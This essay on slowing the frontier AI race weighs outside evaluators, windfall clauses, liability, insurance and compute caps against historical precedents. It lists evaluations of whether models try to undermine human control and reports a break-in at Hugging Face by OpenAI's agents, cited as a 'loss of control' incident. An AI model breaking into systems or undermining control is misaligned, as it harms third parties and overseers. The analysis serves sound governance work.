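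The model probably overstates this rebound. It lets a laboratory spend 75% of its compute on research and 25% on safety, leaving none for customers, because it ignores revenue earned during the race. A company with Anthropic's compute bills couldn't do this. But even with no rebound, a 46% risk is far above 4.1%.

An audit could slow a company down if it found a serious fault and the board stopped training until engineers fixed it. The model doesn't include that possibility. Under the accord, though, the company's own board decides when a problem is fixed, and it still has the same commercial reasons to hurry. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this.

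### Letting outsiders see internal models

In the pacing model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, secrecy can ruin an agreement that two firms would otherwise keep. Evaluators inside the companies could reduce that secrecy, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each let some evaluators in since September.

| Evaluator | Company | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessment | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
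| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological part of a risk report | Narrow scope, and publication needs approval |
| Accenture's Faculty | Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control | Six staff for four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run | Two assessments |
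| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff have Anthropic hardware and office space but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

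OpenAI announced its evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considered them credible but thought OpenAI seemed to be retreating from the promise Altman made in September. The evaluators did win some useful rights. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is allowed to explain the limits on its work publicly, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research group Transluce set out beforehand what it expected to publish.

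But the companies choose their own evaluators. Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they evaluate.

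A bigger problem for a pause is that these evaluators mostly study safety, whereas a rival deciding whether to hold back wants to know how capable the hidden models are. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the commercially sensitive details the company can't share publicly. An evaluator could get around this by confirming each month that a company has no model above an agreed level of capability, without revealing how any model works. In the earlier example of two closely competing firms under a 5% yearly hazard, pacing still held with a secret lead of up to three months, so a monthly report would be frequent enough. OpenAI took a small step towards this kind of openness in November when it released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a fall is a sign of progress.

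Openness about capabilities could also backfire. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that cannot make agreements take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. A company that learned it was only a month behind might hurry to catch up. So capability reports should help most when companies have already made a commitment that can be checked against them.

Evaluators also lack the power to enforce such a commitment. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that evaluators "can look and warn, but not stop". They suggest that companies first publish who can stop a system, then give an outsider that power by contract, and that governments eventually make the arrangement law. A company could sign such a contract alone, but any stop would then put it at a disadvantage while its competitors carried on.

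### Sharing the winner's profits

A windfall clause is a promise to give away a large part of any extreme profits from AI. *The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues, proposed the idea and suggested defining extreme profits relative to world output. Suppose a company promises to give away half of any annual profit above 1% of world output, which is roughly $1.2 trillion. If it earned $2 trillion, it would give away $400 billion. Anthropic, which made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, would give away nothing, so the promise costs a company little while such profits are far off.

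Whether the clause slows the race depends a lot on who gets the money. Armstrong and colleagues model two teams that know each other's strength, where μ is 1 and the loser gets nothing by default. If the winner gives the loser part of its gains, losing is less painful and both teams take fewer risks.

| Share of the gains that the winner hands to the loser | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
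| 10% | 63% |
| 25% | 52% |
| 40% | 30% |
| 50% | 0% |

But if the winner gives half its gains to a charity that neither team cares about, the chance of disaster stays at 67%. The donation halves both the value of winning and what the winner would lose in a disaster, so the two changes cancel. The original proposal was for the money to benefit humanity in general, so in this model it would help only to the extent that the companies valued that benefit.

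The result is better when a company already has a valuable business to protect. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth three times as much as the business each laboratory would have without it. Cutting the prize by two thirds lowers research from 50% of compute to 8.4% and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 48.7%. This reduces the risk slightly more than the 25% safety requirement does, even though nobody does extra safety research.

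Companies might want to sign a windfall clause. Bova, Müller and Harack found that firms in their model gain from joining one in a wide range of situations, and join more often when the race is more dangerous.

A company that promises to give up very large profits may not keep the promise. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything beyond that going to the nonprofit. The restructuring of October 2025 removed the limit, after the Japanese investor SoftBank had made part of its funding conditional on a change of structure. As very large profits became more likely, the limit stood to cost investors more, which gave them more reason to oppose it.

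A tax would be harder to abandon than a voluntary clause, but under either one, investors who expect to keep less of the profit will fund less research, including research on medicines and other useful products. Supporters of a pause may welcome less spending on frontier models, but a threshold based on profit would apply equally to profits from a cancer drug. Sharing profits would also do little to change the incentives of a government that wants AI for military power.

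### Liability and compulsory insurance

Liability makes a company pay for harm it does to others. Under ordinary negligence law, victims have to show that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Either rule can shrink the hazard externality, which is the risk a company imposes on others without paying for it, because a company that expects to pay for other people's losses will count them when it decides how fast to develop AI.

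In the game between firms A and B, the firms face a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma if L, the loss each firm would itself suffer in a disaster, is more than 110. If L were 50 and courts could make each firm pay a further 61 after a disaster, each firm's loss would rise to 111. The firms would then pause if they trusted each other to do so.

Liability works best for accidents that a company would survive, because a bankrupt company can't pay its victims in full. Suppose a laboratory worth $1.5 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage. Its victims could recover at most 15% of their losses, and less if the disaster also made the company's shares worthless. In that case, the shareholders would lose their $1.5 trillion even without liability, so the law gives them no further reason to avoid the worst disasters.

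In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system does limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe. Companies would then pay for taking that risk before a disaster left them unable to pay.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 looks like the kind of case Weil had in mind. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A suit like this can raise the cost of carelessness without a new law from Congress, but it may take years, and by then the company could be several model generations ahead.

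Compulsory insurance would charge companies for risk before any harm occurs. Suppose a company must insure against $100 billion of damage, and its insurer puts the yearly chance of such a loss at 2% if the company races and 1% if it slows down. The yearly premium would be at least $2 billion in the first case and $1 billion in the second. A company with Anthropic's revenue of about $68 billion a year would have little reason to slow down to save $1 billion. If the policy covered $10 trillion, the saving would be $100 billion a year, which would certainly influence the company's decision, but no insurer could pay the claim.

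The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gives owners of American nuclear reactors a financial reason to care about safety at their competitors' plants. Each plant must carry its own insurance, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute to a common fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. A similar fund for AI would make each laboratory pay for its rivals' accidents, the part of the danger it currently has least reason to consider. But the act also limits the industry's liability to roughly $16 billion, and Congress passed it partly to get more reactors built. An AI version could likewise encourage companies to go ahead by leaving the largest losses to the public.

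Insurers may not want to cover AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several, including AIG, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from policies they sell to companies.

Liability can also take useful products off the market. In the early 1980s, lawsuits led several companies to stop making childhood vaccines for the United States, until Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1986. Liability can also discourage openness, because an outside evaluator's report can help people sue. A laboratory that faces very large claims therefore has a reason to let evaluators see less.

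### Limits on compute

A government could instead limit the research itself. In Gan's model, a 10% limit on every laboratory's research lowers the risk about as much as the 25% safety requirement does, and a 5% limit lowers it to 40%. If just one laboratory follows the 5% limit, the risk falls only to 65%.

A limit on the share of compute used for research has to be strict because cutting research compute slows progress by a much smaller proportion. Halving the share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22. One reason is that extra compute has diminishing returns, so losing half of it reduces progress by less than half. The other is that total compute keeps growing. When it doubles every six months, a laboratory that halves its research share is back to its old amount of research compute six months later. The government would therefore have to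 tighten the limit every year or fix the absolute amount of research compute.

A cap on the size of single training runs would be easier to check, since the largest runs occupy huge data centres for weeks. Existing laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶. These laws still let developers train models as large as they like, whereas a cap would prohibit runs above a set size. A cap would not limit progress from better algorithms, as the treaty proposals recognise, and a company could use the compute it saved for many smaller experiments.

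Someone would also have to enforce a pause. The US Commerce Department controls exports of advanced chips and has a centre that tests AI models under voluntary agreements, but it has no general power to limit how large a model an American company may train. Congress would have to give that power to an agency with inspectors who could tell research from ordinary use, which is difficult because the same chips can train models and serve customers. Cloud companies could report large training runs, but Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic and might lose money by reporting its runs.

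Fines may not be enough. If breaking the cap is worth $30 billion to a company and inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to be above $60 billion to deter it. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $2 billion. An agency that could shut off the chips would be a much stronger deterrent.

The most serious objection to a cap is that people would wait longer for any benefits from the next models. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI could prevent 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 600,000 deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill more than 8 billion people, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.0075 percentage points. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the delay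 would have to lower the chance by about 0.4 points.

This comparison seems to favour delay for anyone who takes the danger seriously, but it counts every death equally and ignores how long people might live. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts expected years of life instead. If superintelligence could let people live for centuries, those alive today might rationally accept a substantial risk to get it before they die. Under many of his assumptions, people alive today would do best if developers moved quickly until superintelligence was nearly ready, then paused briefly before full deployment. He deliberately leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct but little from a delay. How long a pause is justified therefore depends on the risk, how much AI would extend life, and how much weight future people get.

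### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for instance, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. Scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules that required more secure laboratories for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much American biology, issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years as the danger began to look smaller.

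Hardly anyone stood to lose money from the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. A scientist who waited might lose a discovery to a rival, but no company yet sold anything made with the technique, and Genentech, the first major company to try, was not founded until 1976. Breaking the pause would have been easy, since many laboratories could do the experiments and nobody inspected them. But the field was small and its members wanted to publish, and publishing an experiment that broke the pause would have revealed it to colleagues who reviewed papers and grant applications.

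The scientists imposed the moratorium on themselves, so politicians didn't have to agree to it. Members of Congress introduced bills to regulate the research in 1977, but none became law. The strongest political intervention came from the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which in 1976 put some of Harvard's planned experiments on hold for several months.

The rules came under more strain once a valuable product was in sight. In 1977, as several groups competed to clone the gene for insulin, researchers in San Francisco used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet approved. They destroyed the result and repeated the work with an approved carrier. One incident proves little, but there had been no such commercial race during the original moratorium.

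The biggest difference between frontier AI and recombinant DNA research in 1974 is how much money is already committed to AI. Anthropic has shareholders, customers and long compute contracts, and it can profit from a model it keeps secret. Berg's letter also covered only a few kinds of experiment, so biologists had plenty of other work to do. A moratorium on one dangerous training method would be much closer to the 1974 case than a pause on all frontier training would be.

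### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used cheap chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their countries' use of the main CFCs within about a decade. They later strengthened the agreement into a near-total ban, and every member of the United Nations has joined it.

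The largest producer, the American company DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, but they brought in only around 2% of its revenue. It opposed regulation for years, then began supporting international limits in 1986. DuPont could develop substitutes, but they were more expensive and would sell only if the law removed cheaper CFCs from the market. An American ban alone would have left European producers free to sell CFCs everywhere else. A common rule protected DuPont from that competition and created a market for its substitutes.

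Any country with a chemical industry could have defected by staying out of the Montreal Protocol. The protocol discouraged this by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, and from 1990 a fund paid developing countries to switch to substitutes. These are selective incentives in Olson's sense. Members report what they produce, import and export, and scientists can check the total by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities took action, and emissions fell again.

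Politicians had an unusually good bargain. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the cuts would cost the United States $21 billion. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country took part, largely because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer (Cass Sunstein, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, 2007). On those figures, the United States was in firm A's position when L is above 590, where restraint is the better choice whatever the other side does. British scientists had also discovered the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, so voters could see the damage on a map before it had done them much harm.

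No comparable estimate shows that the United States would gain by pausing AI alone, and its leaders disagree about whether the danger exists. Foreign scientists can't detect a secret training run by measuring the air, as they can with CFC emissions. A country that cheated on an AI pause might also hope for a lasting military advantage, whereas cheating on CFCs brought some extra sales. AI companies have no substitute to sell in place of more capable models, but a law that allowed only demonstrably safe models could give the company with the best safety methods a reason like DuPont's to support the law.

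The trade restrictions are easier to copy because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. The treaty proposal described earlier would deny those chips to countries that stayed out. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China, so this threat would put less pressure on China than the threat of losing trade in CFCs put on countries outside that agreement. The United States could offer China more chips in exchange for joining, but if the agreement later collapsed, China could use them to develop frontier AI faster.
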